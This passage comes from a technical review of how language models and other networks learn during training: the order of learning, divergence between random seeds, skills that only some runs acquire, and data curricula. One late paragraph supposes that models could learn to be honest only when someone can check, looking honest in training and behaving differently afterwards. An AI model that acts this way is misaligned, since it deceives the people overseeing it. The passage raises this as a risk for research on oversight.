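If the order came from the architecture, a different kind of network might learn in a different order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with Mamba and RWKV, which carry information along a text in other ways. The study analysed 1,418 checkpoints, including those of the PolyPythias.

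They compared each model's predictions with those of n-grams, which are counts of word sequences. To guess what follows "the cat sat on the", a 1-gram ignores the context and favours words that are common overall. A 2-gram counts which words follow "the", and a 5-gram counts which words follow "cat sat on the".

Every model went through the same phases. Its predictions first moved towards the frequencies of single words, then away from those and towards 5-gram counts, and then changed more slowly. When word frequency had the most influence, a formula that combined it with 5-gram counts and similarity of meaning accounted for 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in a model's predictions. At the end of training, the formula still accounted for at least half, even in the largest models.

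The timing was less regular, and model size alone did not predict it. Larger Pythia models usually reached a phase earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of two GPT-2 models got there first.

The most direct comparison trained 18 new models, six from each of the three architectures, on the same text at the same steps. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities correlated at .93 or higher, even between architectures. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause of the phases. Their results support this for the start of training, but the Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. An average over tens of thousands of ordinary words would also barely reflect a rare behaviour, even if the models differed greatly on it.

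### Why there should be an order

Many experiments show that networks trained by gradient descent learn simple functions before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed exactly how such an order arises in a network simple enough to solve by hand.

The network is linear, with an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer. Each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so the network's output is *y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Suppose it has to learn the features of living things. The difference between animals and plants affects many features, such as moving and having roots, while the difference between a robin and a canary affects only a few. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the relation between inputs and outputs into separate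 patterns like these and gives each one a strength *s*.

For a single pattern, let *a* be the size of the weights that carry it into the hidden layer and *b* the size of those that carry it out. The network's current version of the pattern has strength *u* = *ab*, and learning is complete when *u* reaches *s*. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the two sizes as follows:

τ d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*),  τ d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

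The constant τ is one divided by the learning rate and serves as the unit of time. Each layer's growth is proportional to the other layer's size, so when both are tiny, hardly anything happens. If the two start out equal, which is a reasonable approximation for small random weights, they stay equal. Since d*u*/d*t* = *a* d*b*/d*t* + *b* d*a*/d*t*, the pattern then follows

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

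Biologists use the same equation for a population with a limited food supply. Growth is exponential at first, at a rate proportional to *s*, and it levels off as *u* approaches *s*. On a graph, the pattern seems absent for a long time and then appears quite suddenly. Solving the equation gives the time at which a pattern that starts at size *u*₀ is half learned:

*t*½ = (τ/2*s*) ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀)

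For patterns with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the times in units of τ are:

| Starting size *u*₀ | *s* = 4 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| 0.0001 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 4.61 |

Starting every pattern ten times smaller delays them all, the weakest most, but doesn't change their order. This is because the starting size appears only inside the logarithm, while the strength also divides the whole expression. The order can change if patterns start at different sizes. A pattern of strength 2 would have to start about 500 times smaller than a pattern of strength 1 to fall behind it. With strengths of 1.1 and 1, the order reverses if the stronger pattern starts at half the size of the weaker one.

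This network learns patterns of clearly different strengths in the same order whatever its starting weights, so the order is canalized against those differences, but the timing is not. When patterns have nearly equal strengths, their order depends on the seed. No part of the network buffers the order, so its stability is a by-product of how the network learns, just as stability was a by-product in the gap genes. This fits the language-model studies, which found that the order was mostly the same across models while the timing varied.

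In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend the idea to other kinds of network, including simple versions of attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different tokens. They describe training as a series of plateaus. On each plateau the gradient nearly vanishes, and the loss drops again only when one more unit, such as a hidden neuron or an attention head, comes into use. In this account, a simple function is one that needs few units. Learning speeds differ because of the data in linear networks, but because of differences between the heads' starting weights in simple attention networks, so the seed should matter more in the latter. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the same network can learn smoothly, without stages, if it starts from different weights.

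### Where the explanation stops

The derivation by Saxe and colleagues assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the weights start small, and that the patterns do not interfere with each other. Simulations that started from small random weights stayed close to the formula. So did a nonlinear network on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this result probably depends on the task. They expect the formula to become inaccurate once a nonlinear network leaves the early, almost linear part of training. The equations also use the whole data set at every step, so they do not cover the effect of changing the order of the data.

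A more important gap is that, in the model, each pattern develops independently and none is built from others. The model can therefore explain why strong regularities come first, but not why composite skills tend to follow their components. It does help explain the word-count phases, if single-word frequencies are the strongest pattern in a text because they matter for every prediction. Waddington's idea that some things can't develop until others have is a more likely explanation for the later part of the implicit curriculum.

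Independent patterns are also all learned eventually, but in practice some patterns may never be. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes networks trained on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling the complex features left performance perfect. Learning the simple feature had probably removed almost all the error, leaving little to drive further learning. So even if the order of learning is entirely predictable, a model may never reach the stage a developer is waiting for.

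The order also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, a recent optimizer that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon rescales each update so that it is about equally large in every direction. In a simplified version applied to the linear network, *a* and *b* grow at a constant rate *r* whatever the strength of the pattern. Then *u* = (*rt*)², and the network finishes learning a pattern of strength *s* at time √*s*/*r*. For strengths of 4, 2 and 1, that gives times of 2, 1.41 and 1 in units of 1/*r*. The network finishes learning the weakest pattern first, so changing only the optimizer reverses the order.

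Dragutinović and colleagues found a related effect with the full version of Muon in a small image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. Under ordinary gradient descent, the network relied on the digit's shape for much of its training and only later began to use the pixel. Under Muon, it began to use the pixel sooner and eventually relied on it more than on the shape. When they made the pixel brighter, ordinary gradient descent lost its advantage, because the pixel was now the stronger pattern.

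They did not test language models at full scale, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Michaelov and colleagues set out to compare optimizers. We therefore don't know whether the implicit curriculum would look the same under Muon. Developers who had learned the order of skills with one optimizer would need to measure it again before relying on it with another.

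## When do training runs diverge, and what makes them more alike?

Two training runs that start with only one weight different can finish with very different weights throughout. The same small difference usually has much less effect if it arises later in training. How much the divergence matters depends on the measurement. Runs with unrelated weights often have nearly the same average score, but one may have a skill that the other lacks.

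### The line between two models

The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how different two models are. If someone swaps two neurons in a network together with all their connections, every output stays the same, but the list of weights changes. Researchers therefore also look at the models in between. They mix each weight of one model with the matching weight of the other, in the same proportion throughout, and test the resulting network. The barrier between models with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ is

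*B* = max *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½(*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂))

where *E* is the error and the maximum is over all α from 0 to 1. If both models get 8 per cent of answers wrong and the worst mixture gets 50 per cent wrong, the barrier is 42 points. When the barrier is about zero, the models have linear mode connectivity, and researchers describe them as lying in the same basin of the loss surface.

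Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used the barrier to find when the outcome of a run stops depending on chance. They trained image classifiers for a set number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. When they made the copies before training began, the worst mixtures of the finished networks did no better than guessing, except in the smallest network. The barrier fell almost to zero when they made the copies later, after 3 per cent of training for a small network called ResNet-20 and 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50, which was trained on many more photographs.

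Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result by itself. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of two networks for the full length of a normal run, starting from the moment of copying, and the barriers hardly changed.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, likewise found that the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data) determine which basin an image classifier ends up in. They also replaced partly trained networks with linear approximations and continued training those. The approximations did as well as the full networks when the switch came 15 to 45 per cent of the way through training. Later training therefore seems much simpler than early training.

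### Disturbing a single weight

The copies in those experiments were trained on different data until the end of training, so the disturbance never stopped. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) disturbed networks only once. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and added small random numbers to the weights of one copy. They then trained both to the end on the same batches in the same order and measured the barrier between them. This is the recovery test needed to detect homeorhesis, since the undisturbed copy shows where the disturbed one would have gone.

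A network disturbed at the very start of training did not return to its original course. A change about one ten-thousandth the size of the starting weights was enough to produce a large barrier, and so was a change to a single weight. The same disturbances had much less effect after about 125 of the main network's 25,000 training steps, or 0.5 per cent. By the middle of training, only a change about a tenth the size of the starting weights still produced a barrier.

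A simple calculation shows how such a small gap can grow. Let *d* be the gap between the two copies in one weight, and let *h* be the curvature of the loss there, which is positive in a bowl and negative on a ridge. One step of gradient descent changes the gap to about

*d*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − η*h*) *d*ₜ

The gap shrinks where the loss surface curves gently upward and grows where it curves downward. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature *h* of −1, it grows by 10 per cent per step and almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. The gap also grows if η*h* is more than 2, because each step then overshoots the minimum and lands farther away. These results hold only while the curvature stays the same, and in real networks it changes constantly. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth over the course of training but didn't find it in the weights or the barriers.

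The two copies might still have been the same network with its neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would line them up, but the barriers stayed as high as before. A better search might succeed, but they think it more likely that the copies had learned to do the task differently. The copies' accuracy was 88 to 90 per cent in every version of the experiment.

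Training runs of large language models can also diverge without any deliberate disturbance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes runs of a model with a billion weights that differed from the first step, despite sharing a seed, code and settings. One rerun ended with weights almost unrelated to the original's.

### Settings that steady a run

Training programs usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start, which is called warm-up. When Kwok and colleagues extended the warm-up from 2 to 20 per cent of training, the networks became less sensitive to early disturbances. Based on the formula for the gap, this may be because a lower learning rate slows growth on a ridge and prevents overshooting in a steep bowl. Larger batches also helped. The most effective single change was to make the network wider and shallower, with 8 layers instead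 of 20 and a similar number of weights. A wide, shallow network with a long warm-up was steadier still, but no setting they tried removed the early instability, and even in this network a disturbance at the very start produced a barrier.

Two common choices made it worse. One was Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The other was weight decay, a regularizer that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

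*w*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) *w*ₜ − η ∇*L*

where λ sets the strength of the decay. This is surprising, because weight decay changes the growth factor for the gap to 1 − η(*h* + λ) and so should pull the two copies together. Kwok and colleagues suspect that weight decay also changes the curvature of the regions that training passes through. If it leads to steeper ones, that could outweigh the direct effect. They did not test this explanation.

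Pretrained networks are much less sensitive to disturbance during further training than new ones, but more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and trained each on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the last checkpoint was the most sensitive. OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they trained it on school mathematics problems. They suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. Developers turn pretrained models into assistants through further training, so they can't assume that longer pretraining will make the result more repeatable.

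### Runs that fork

A barrier compares two finished models, but two runs can reach similar ends by different routes. Hu, Chen and colleagues traced these routes with a hidden Markov model in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023). Van der Wal and colleagues later used the same method to sort the PolyPythias' checkpoints into states.

Forty training runs of ResNet18, an image classifier, all went through the same states in the same order. Hu and colleagues then removed two standard parts of the network: batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Without them, the runs split between two paths near the start. Runs on one path took about 3,500 steps on average to reach 40 per cent accuracy, while runs on the other took about 7,300. Of the 40 runs, 29 followed the faster path and 12 followed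 the slower one, counting one run that followed both.

Hu and colleagues also did the reverse, making varied runs more alike. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 plus 50 gives 37. Networks often memorize the training examples for such a task long before they can answer new ones correctly. The runs took several routes, and some generalized thousands of epochs before others. The researchers then added layer normalization, another way of rescaling signals, and cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256. (One figure caption mentions a lower learning rate instead, but the main text and settings table both give the smaller batch.) All 40 runs now followed one path and learned the task about 30 times faster, so the original differences came from the training recipe rather than the task.

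Hu and colleagues' use of smaller batches is surprising, since Kwok and colleagues found that larger ones made image classifiers steadier. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Hu and colleagues studied a different task and measured routes instead of barriers. They also changed batch size and layer normalization together, so layer normalization may account for the whole effect.

The evidence on regularizers is similarly mixed. Hu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who used weight decay to make networks generalize sooner on tasks like the remainder problem, but in their own experiments, the runs that forked had the same weight decay as those that didn't. Data augmentation has clearer support. It alters the training pictures at random, such as by flipping or shifting them, so that a network can't rely on accidental details. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with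 Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained image classifiers either without augmentation or with only a fifth of the pictures. Both changes lowered average accuracy to about 87.5 per cent, but scores varied 3.5 times as much between runs without augmentation as between runs with fewer pictures. None of these experiments tested a regularizer aimed at a disposition such as honesty.

Language models mostly seem to follow a single route through training. Forty-eight of the 50 PolyPythias did, and *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a shared sequence of states across several data orders. But Hu and colleagues analysed five BERT runs in which the average weight at first moved one way in two runs and the opposite way in the other three, before reaching about the same value in all five. The loss fell at about the same rate in every run, so a developer who watched only the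 loss would have missed this difference.

### From weights to predictions

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) ran the recovery test on a language model from the start of pretraining. They trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 for 9,536 steps. At step 200, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch with a text containing a short passage, then compared the model with a twin that was identical until that step and received no passage. They used three kinds of passage: one about a real person, one about an invented person, and one made of random characters. They trained eight models with each kind, using different seeds, and eight twins, for a total of 32.

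Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two readable passages still predicted it slightly better than models that had seen the other, with a loss about 0.04 lower. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. But the weights of a disturbed model and its twin kept moving apart for the first half of training. The final distance between them was 44 per cent of the distance between models with different seeds, and it was almost the same for all three passages. The barrier between them was only 3 per cent of that between models with different seeds.

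The gap in loss on ordinary training text between a disturbed model and its twin peaked at about 0.01 roughly 100 steps after the disturbance, then shrank to about 0.0015 by the end. So the disturbed models' predictions moved back towards those of their twins, but their weights did not. The learning rate also fell tenfold over the same period, which could have narrowed the gap. And the models had completed 2 per cent of their training by step 200, so the most sensitive period may already have passed.

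Even the models with different seeds, which had large barriers between them, were more alike than their weights suggest. Speck and Shepard compared how the models represented the same texts internally, using a measure that ignores how the neurons encode the information. Every layer scored between 0.88 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Two models that can't simply be averaged because of a high barrier therefore don't necessarily behave differently.

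Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared behaviour directly. For five PolyPythia runs of each size, they measured how far apart two models' predictions were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) ln(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*))

where *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the probabilities that the two models give to *s* as the next token. It is zero when the models agree exactly. Fehlauer and colleagues prefer it to a correlation, because two models can rank words in the same way, and so correlate almost perfectly, while one is much more confident than the other. The correlations of .93 and above that Michaelov and colleagues found between architectures could hide differences of that kind.

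For about the first 16 steps, all models gave every token roughly the same probability. They then converged sharply until about step 256, while they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged just as sharply, because each began to use context in its own way. Then they slowly converged again. The loss fell throughout, so the models kept improving even while they diverged.

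Larger models converged faster in the last phase, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of common words and of function words such as "the" became similar across seeds, but for rare words the models ended further apart than at the start of training. The slow convergence began at about the time the models learned to use text from much earlier in a passage. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the attention heads behind this ability may stabilize training, but their only evidence is that the two changes coincide.

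Temporary failures can be as regular across training runs as skills. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested nine PolyPythia runs with 160 million weights on a two-choice task built around a repeated name. At one point in training, all nine scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, whether the runs differed in their starting weights, their data order or both. Their lowest scores ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 per cent, so a developer could have predicted the dip but not its depth.

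Two other comparisons of language models suggest that the broad course of learning is similar across runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the kinds of text contributing most and least to learning changed similarly across seeds, except in one failed run of a model with 410 million weights. Data order may have mattered somewhat more than the starting weights. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compares two OLMo models trained on partly different data. Even after 70 per cent of training, their losses rose and fell together from batch to batch. This is only weak evidence that the models were alike, because some batches are harder than others for any model.

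### Skills that only some runs learn

The runs described so far differed mostly in degree, but for some skills the results fall into two separate groups. This happened when Zhao and colleagues retrained 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-weight model, on data containing 10 per cent exam questions. With 5 per cent, most copies scored near zero, and above 20 per cent, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or better. More examples of the skill thus made the runs more alike, as using a larger model had.

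The scoring could have created the split, since an answer in the wrong format earns nothing however close the model came. To check, Zhao and colleagues looked at the loss on the exam questions, which has no pass/fail threshold, and found that the losses still fell into two groups.

They studied the same effect in small transformers that learned to add. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they had to learn a method that works on longer numbers than they had seen. They trained 200 seeds for each size of network. The smallest networks never passed the test. Once a network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some seeds did very well while others failed. As the networks grew further, the share of successful seeds rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at one size. Someone who trained only one network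 of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance, at a size that depended on the seed, even though only the chance of success had changed.

Larger models are sometimes less alike. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so that "the dog that can swim will bark" becomes "will the dog that can swim bark?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules, although other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. With three layers, most networks used the correct rule about 70 per cent of the time. With six layers, the networks varied more between runs, as most used the correct rule every time but some never did. Even when all the other sentences favoured the correct rule, some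 networks learned the crude one.

A few repeated runs are not enough to find such splits. If 30 per cent of runs learn a skill, a developer who tries three seeds has a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) of missing it every time and concluding that the model can't learn it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the skill at least once, the developer would need nine runs, or 59 for a harmful behaviour that appears in one run out of twenty. Nobody can afford that many runs of a frontier model, so developers would have to look for splits in small models, where the odds may be different.

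### Is seed variation mostly harmless?

Jordan's work makes the best argument that most of this variation doesn't matter. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The luckiest run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the unluckiest on a set of 10,000 test pictures. He then split those pictures in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the lucky seeds had not produced better classifiers.

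Chance errors on individual pictures explain almost all of the spread. If a share *e*ᵢ of runs gets picture *i* wrong, and errors on different pictures are independent, then the variance of the score on *n* pictures is

(1/*n*²) Σ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ)

For Jordan's classifier, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Variances add, so real differences in quality account for a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points. Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033.

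This is strong evidence about average accuracy on pictures like those in the training data, but Jordan found exceptions in other settings. When he took classifiers trained on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object, the real differences between runs were more than seven times as large as on photographs. When he gave a large version of BERT further training on a language task, the real differences between runs had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, about ten times that of a smaller version.

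Jordan's results are also compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because an average score can stay steady across runs while the individual skills behind it vary. Suppose that a test covers 1,000 unrelated skills and that each run has a 30 per cent chance of learning each one. The average score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so nearly every run would score between 27 and 33 per cent, but any two runs would differ on about 420 of the skills. Real skills are not independent random draws, but the example shows why a steady average is weak evidence that runs will agree on any particular skill.

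### Which measurements are canalized?

Average loss and average accuracy on familiar data are canalized against ordinary changes of seed. The broad sequence of phases in small language models is too, apart from occasional failed runs. In larger models, predictions of common words are probably canalized as well. The weights are not canalized early in training, though those of image classifiers become much steadier later. Answers to individual questions, predictions of rare words, and skills that a model has only just enough capacity or data to learn are not canalized either. Warm-up, normalization and more examples of a skill can all make runs more alike, but each has worked for particular measurements in particular models, and nobody has shown that making runs more alike on one measurement makes them more alike on the others.

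None of these experiments measured whether a model deceives or defers to people. If these dispositions behave like the question-forming rules, the steady averages will be a poor guide to them. Examples of a model telling the truth usually fit both a habit of always being honest and a habit of being honest only when someone can check, just as the training questions fitted both rules. Models trained from different seeds could therefore look equally honest in training and behave differently afterwards.

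## Does reordering the training data change the stages?

Reordering the training data can change how soon a language model learns particular things, but there is little evidence that it changes the sequence of stages. Runs with different seeds already see their data in different orders, but those orders are all random, so every part of training gets about the same mixture. Putting the code first or the hardest text last is a much larger change.

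Curriculum learning, named in a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, means training on data in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. Developers of current models use a coarse version. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and reasoning, then training on 50 or 100 billion tokens that teach the model to handle long documents. Meta's report on Llama 3 also describes changes to the data mixture during pretraining. *ZGCM-1* (2026) has five phases, the last with texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Developers choose these data phases to improve particular skills, and the model itself may or may not develop in matching stages.

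### The same text in four orders

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested this directly. They cut a large text collection called the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained Pythia models on the same samples in four orders. One order was random. For the others, they scored every sample and sorted from low to high by one of these:

- the average age at which people learn its words
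- the average frequency of its words in English, on a logarithmic scale
- the variety of its verbs, meaning the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number, so that a sample with 16 verbs, 8 of them different, scores 2

They trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens in each order. For a model with 1 billion weights, they had the resources to test only the random and verb orders.

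Sorting by frequency puts samples full of rare words first. Many of these are easy for models to predict despite the rare words, because they are computer code. All three scores correlated positively with the models' loss, at .62 to .76 on average, so they are rough measures of difficulty. They are least reliable at the extremes. For example, the samples with the most varied verbs include Spanish–English vocabulary lists.

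Elgaar and Amiri then used a hidden Markov model of the weights to look for phases, as van der Wal and colleagues had done, fitting one such model to all four orders. Every order produced the same sequence of phases, but the time spent in each phase differed. Sorting by word frequency kept the models in the second phase longer, and the other two sorted orders kept them in the third longer. The researchers ran this analysis only on the 14-million-weight models.

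The order also affected some grammar tests. In these tests, a model sees two similar sentences and should give the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One test checks whether the model prefers "what she bought" to "what she bought the vase". Another covers phrases such as "at least" and "at most". The final scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
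|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What she bought" | Verb variety | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| "What she bought" | Random | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| "At least", "at most" | Word frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 |
| "At least", "at most" | Random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Sorting by verb variety raised scores on the first test by 12 to 19 points in the three smallest models but did not raise them in the largest. Sorting by word frequency lowered scores on the second test by 14 points on average. Chance probably accounts for part of these differences, because Elgaar and Amiri picked the tests on which the orders differed most and trained with several seeds only at the two smallest sizes.

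They also measured how noisy the gradients were, using the gradient noise scale,

*N* = tr(Σ) / |*G*|²

where *G* is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the individual gradients around it. In models of up to 70 million weights, random order tended to give noisier gradients than the sorted orders. Late in training, the loss of small models trained in random order even began to rise. Elgaar and Amiri connect this to the last layer of a small model, which has too few dimensions to represent the probabilities of a large vocabulary. The sorted orders largely avoided the problem, but the differences were small at 410 million weights. They were also hard to see in runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have missed them.

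As a check, Elgaar and Amiri trained a 31-million-weight model with the verb order reversed. It did worse on a set of eight benchmarks for most of training and didn't show the original order's advantage at the end. The direction of sorting therefore matters, but the reason is less clear, because sorting also changes when the model trains on each source. The frequency order, for example, put more programming sites early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages late. Reversing an order also reverses its sequence of sources, so this check can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source. Sorting the samples within each source would help, but they leave that to future work.

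### Robust phases or a coarse measurement?

One explanation for the shared phases is that their sequence is already canalized, so a curriculum has little effect on it. This would fit the regular phases across PolyPythias models trained with different random seeds, and those that Michaelov and colleagues found in models trained on different text collections.

The other explanation is that five states inferred from 14 summaries of the weights are too coarse to show changes in particular skills. The grammar scores support this, since 14-million-weight models that went through the same phases ended 12 points apart on one test and 26 on another. The summaries may also depend mostly on what all the runs shared, such as the optimizer and learning-rate schedule, which affect how fast the weights grow and when they settle, whatever the text. Repeating one data order with several learning-rate schedules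 would show how much of the sequence of states comes from the schedule.

Both explanations can be right, but for staged oversight, the order of skills matters more than the order of weight statistics. Researchers could check whether sorting the data changes the order of skills by testing the checkpoints from the sorted runs on the tasks of Liu and colleagues and comparing when each skill emerges.

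### Why many curricula disappoint

Most attempts to design a better order by hand have failed or helped only a little. Many entries to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, used curricula. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes several that did no better than random order and one, based on six linguistic measures of complexity, that beat it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) concludes that hand-made orders give no consistent gain, while orders based on the model's own responses to the data have a substantial effect. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues studied over 200 models in *Beyond Random Sampling* and found curricula useful mainly as a warm-up at the start of training.

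The learning rate may explain some of the failures. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, so a model given the best text last trains on that text when each step changes the weights least. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens sorted from low to high quality. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order clearly beat random order. Most of the advantage disappeared with a standard schedule that cut the rate to 1/300 of its peak. They recovered it by lowering the rate less and averaging the last few checkpoints, which raised benchmark scores by 1.64 per cent over the usual method.

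Other teams have found the same dependence on the schedule. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), extra curated data in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly hurt when the rate had been falling gradually. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), researchers recomputed a finished model's loss on every training batch to see which parts of training it had retained best. Placing high-quality data at the best-retained point gave the best results, and that point depended on the optimizer's settings.

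Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, derived an approximate formula for the remaining error of a simple linear model at time *t*:

*E*(*t*) ≈ *t*^(−*c*) + η ∫₀ᵗ *K*(*t* − *u*) σ²(*u*)/*b*(*u*) d*u*, with *K*(*x*) = (*x* + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))

The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and *c* is larger for easier problems. The integral adds up the noise from all earlier data, where σ² is the noise in the data at time *u* and *b* is the batch size. The function *K* sets how quickly the effect of old noise fades. Here β describes how unequal the strengths of the patterns in the data are, and if it is 2, noise from 99 units of time ago counts a thousandth as much as noise from now. So with a constant batch size, it is best to use the cleanest data last.

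Based on the theory, Zhu and colleagues cut the batch size when the good data began and raised it again at the end. This improved a 15-billion-weight model by 1.7 points on average over a standard schedule. The fading is more interesting for canalization, because the linear model almost completely recovers from a period of bad data. But the theory treats bad data only as random error around the right answers, so it does not cover data that teach a network to look for the wrong things.

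### Early data with lasting effects

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, by Achille, Rovere and Soatto, describes periods early in training when poor input can permanently impair an image classifier's skill, much as an untreated cataract in infancy can impair a person's sight. Training on blurred pictures did lasting damage, but training on upside-down ones did not. An earlier version, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), reports that even noise did less harm than blur. A network trained on blurred pictures learns that the world has no fine detail, whereas noise contains nothing to learn.

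The damage isn't always permanent. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and found that resetting the learning rate to its starting value after the bad data almost closed the gap. In the 2017 version, critical periods appeared even at a constant learning rate, so a falling rate can't be the only cause, though Pawlak suggests that a constant but low rate can also trap a network. Resetting the rate worked less well when only some categories of picture had been degraded. The network kept confusing those categories even when its overall accuracy was high.

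*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models of 100 million to 1 billion weights. Models trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training ended with a higher loss on English than models that began with English. But the models that began with English also trained on about twice as much English, so the comparison doesn't isolate order. Harwani and Zheng argue that training was long enough for this not to matter much. Their experiments on small image classifiers are more convincing, because training on the later data continued until performance stopped improving. The harm from early data with random labels shrank sharply as these classifiers grew wider.

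Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested timing more cleanly in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They trained a 135-million-weight model on ordinary text and, at one point in the run, on an artificial task, which was to follow instructions to add items to a pile or take the top one off, then list what was left. They then trained the model to answer questions that require several linked facts. The artificial task helped most when it came before all the text and less when it came partway through, and it gave no average benefit when it came after. When it came first, the advantage lasted throughout pretraining, although the loss on ordinary text was about the same with or without it.

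Early data can also determine where a structure forms. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. After "a b c a b", for example, they help the model predict "c". When the team trained the same random network three times with different word representations and data orders, the induction heads appeared in different places each time. When the team first trained the network on English, the heads appeared in nearly the same places in all three runs, because later training reused the heads that already existed. By this report's definition, the early training canalized their position.

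The benefit to the model's predictions was mostly temporary. English pretraining lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by about 30 per cent at most, but by only 4 per cent after 100 million words. The early data made induction heads form sooner, and most of the advantage disappeared once models without that data had formed their own.

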